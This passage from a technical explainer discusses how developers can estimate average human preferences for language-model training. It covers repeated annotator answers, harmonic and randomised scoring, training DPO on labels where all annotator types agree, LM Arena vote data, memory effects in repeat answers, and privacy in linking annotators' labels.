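
The randomised method uses the length of the streak at the start of a person's answers. If the first $k$ answers all favour one option and the next does not, scoring that option $H_k$ gives the exact utility gap on average. A very consistent person might have to answer indefinitely, so the method stops at a random point and gives more weight to the later terms to compensate. It still occasionally needs as many answers as the harmonic score.

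Sometimes one answer is enough, as in the first row. Aiyer and Shao also built a population from human votes on LM Arena, a public site where users compare responses from two language models. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups and fitted separate scores for each. With the natural mix of prompts, one comparison per context gave the right ranking. They then reweighted the groups to make the naive method go wrong, while keeping every model's average utility the same. In that case the naive method needed 96 repeats and the harmonic score needed four. A developer with only single labels can't tell which kind of population produced them.

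Collecting only a few repeats per person still requires many people, because the bounds on the number of contexts grow at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$. On the reweighted LM Arena population, with 32 answers per context, the harmonic score found the full ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in 99.95% with a million. The naive method found it in 3% with 100,000 contexts and in none with a million, because more data only made its wrong ranking more certain.

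Existing data usually contain too few repeats for these methods. LM Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. Votes would count as repeats only if the same user compared the same pair of models on the same task, so the number of usable votes per user is probably much lower.

### One label from every annotator type

If the developer knows the annotator types and can get a label from each on every pair, there is a way to learn the average utility gap without repeats. Shirali and colleagues train only on pairs where all the types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a type with utility gap $\Delta_u$ chooses $a$ are $e^{\Delta_u}$. With $n$ equally common types, the odds that all choose $a$ rather than all choose $b$ are therefore

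$$\prod_{u=1}^{n}e^{\Delta_u}=e^{n\bar\Delta},$$

which depends only on the average gap $\bar\Delta$. DPO can learn from these unanimous labels if its loss multiplies the policy's implied gap by $n$.

In the 98%/38% example, we can treat the population as five equally common types, four of which share the same utilities. All five types agree on $b$ in 2.04% of cases and on $a$ in 0.30%. When they agree, the odds of $b$ over $a$ are 6.9 to 1, and $\ln(6.9)/5=0.39$, which is the correct average gap. The drawback is that the method discards the other 97.7% of cases, in which the types disagree.

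The discarded labels are hard to use because their odds depend on more than the average. Suppose two types choose $a$ and three choose $b$. The odds of this pattern against its exact reverse depend on the sum of the first two types' gaps minus the sum of the other three. Two populations can have the same average gap and different odds here, but a single policy represents only the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that sees the responses only through the policy and the reference model must discard every disagreement. (A loss is consistent here if it leads to the policy with the best average utility, given unlimited data.)

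In the earlier Llama-3-8B test, this method raised agreement with average utility by about four percentage points, or 368 test pairs, for both reward models and DPO. But the test did not have to discard any pairs, because the researchers redrew the three simulated types' choices for each pair until all three matched. In the five-type example, this would take about 43 rounds, or 214 labels, for a single pair, which is more independent answers than real annotators could provide.

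A cautious developer also has more reason than most to keep the disagreements, since they show which responses some types reject. Training a separate reward model for each type uses all the labels. This takes more compute and storage, but it lets the developer apply any risk rule to the results, including worst-case regret.

### Memory, changed minds and stored identities

Methods that use repeats all assume that a person's second answer is a fresh judgement. Suppose everyone is undecided, so that two people disagree half the time, a person's two answers also differ half the time, and $\tau$ is 0. If 60% of people remember their first answer and repeat it, the rate of self-contradiction falls from 50% to 20%, and the estimated $\tau$ is 0.6. The developer would wrongly conclude that people fall into opposed camps.

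Memory would also undo the benefit of Aiyer and Shao's method. If everyone remembered and repeated their first answer, each person's score would be $+H_d$ or $-H_d$, and the average would depend only on the share of first answers favouring each option. The developer would pay for $d$ answers per person but learn no more than from one. Swapping the positions of the responses and mixing in other questions should make it harder to answer from memory.

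Waiting longer also helps people forget their first answers, but it gives them time to change their minds. If two equal camps are firmly opposed and 10% of people have switched sides by the second session, the estimated $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.8. An annotator's fatigue may look like a lasting difference between people if the two questions are an hour apart, but like noise if they are a month apart. A developer could use several delays and check whether the estimate changes. If it falls sharply between an hour and a week, memory or temporary states probably account for much of the early agreement.

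Some people may not want a company to keep a record linking their answers, particularly on health, religion or politics. Even without a name, a long list of unusual preferences might identify someone. The company can collect repeats without keeping such a record by asking an annotator the same question twice, storing the two answers together and deleting the code used to match them. It can do the same with pairs of different questions for corrected DPO. Inferring annotator types requires longer histories, so the privacy risk is greater.

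Linking should also be optional, but the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Someone with an eating disorder might label advice on fasting anonymously but decline to have that label linked to their other labels. The linked sample would miss the context the developer most needs to find. Comparing the anonymous labels of people who accept and refuse linking would reveal some of this difference, but not if those who refuse also stop labelling.
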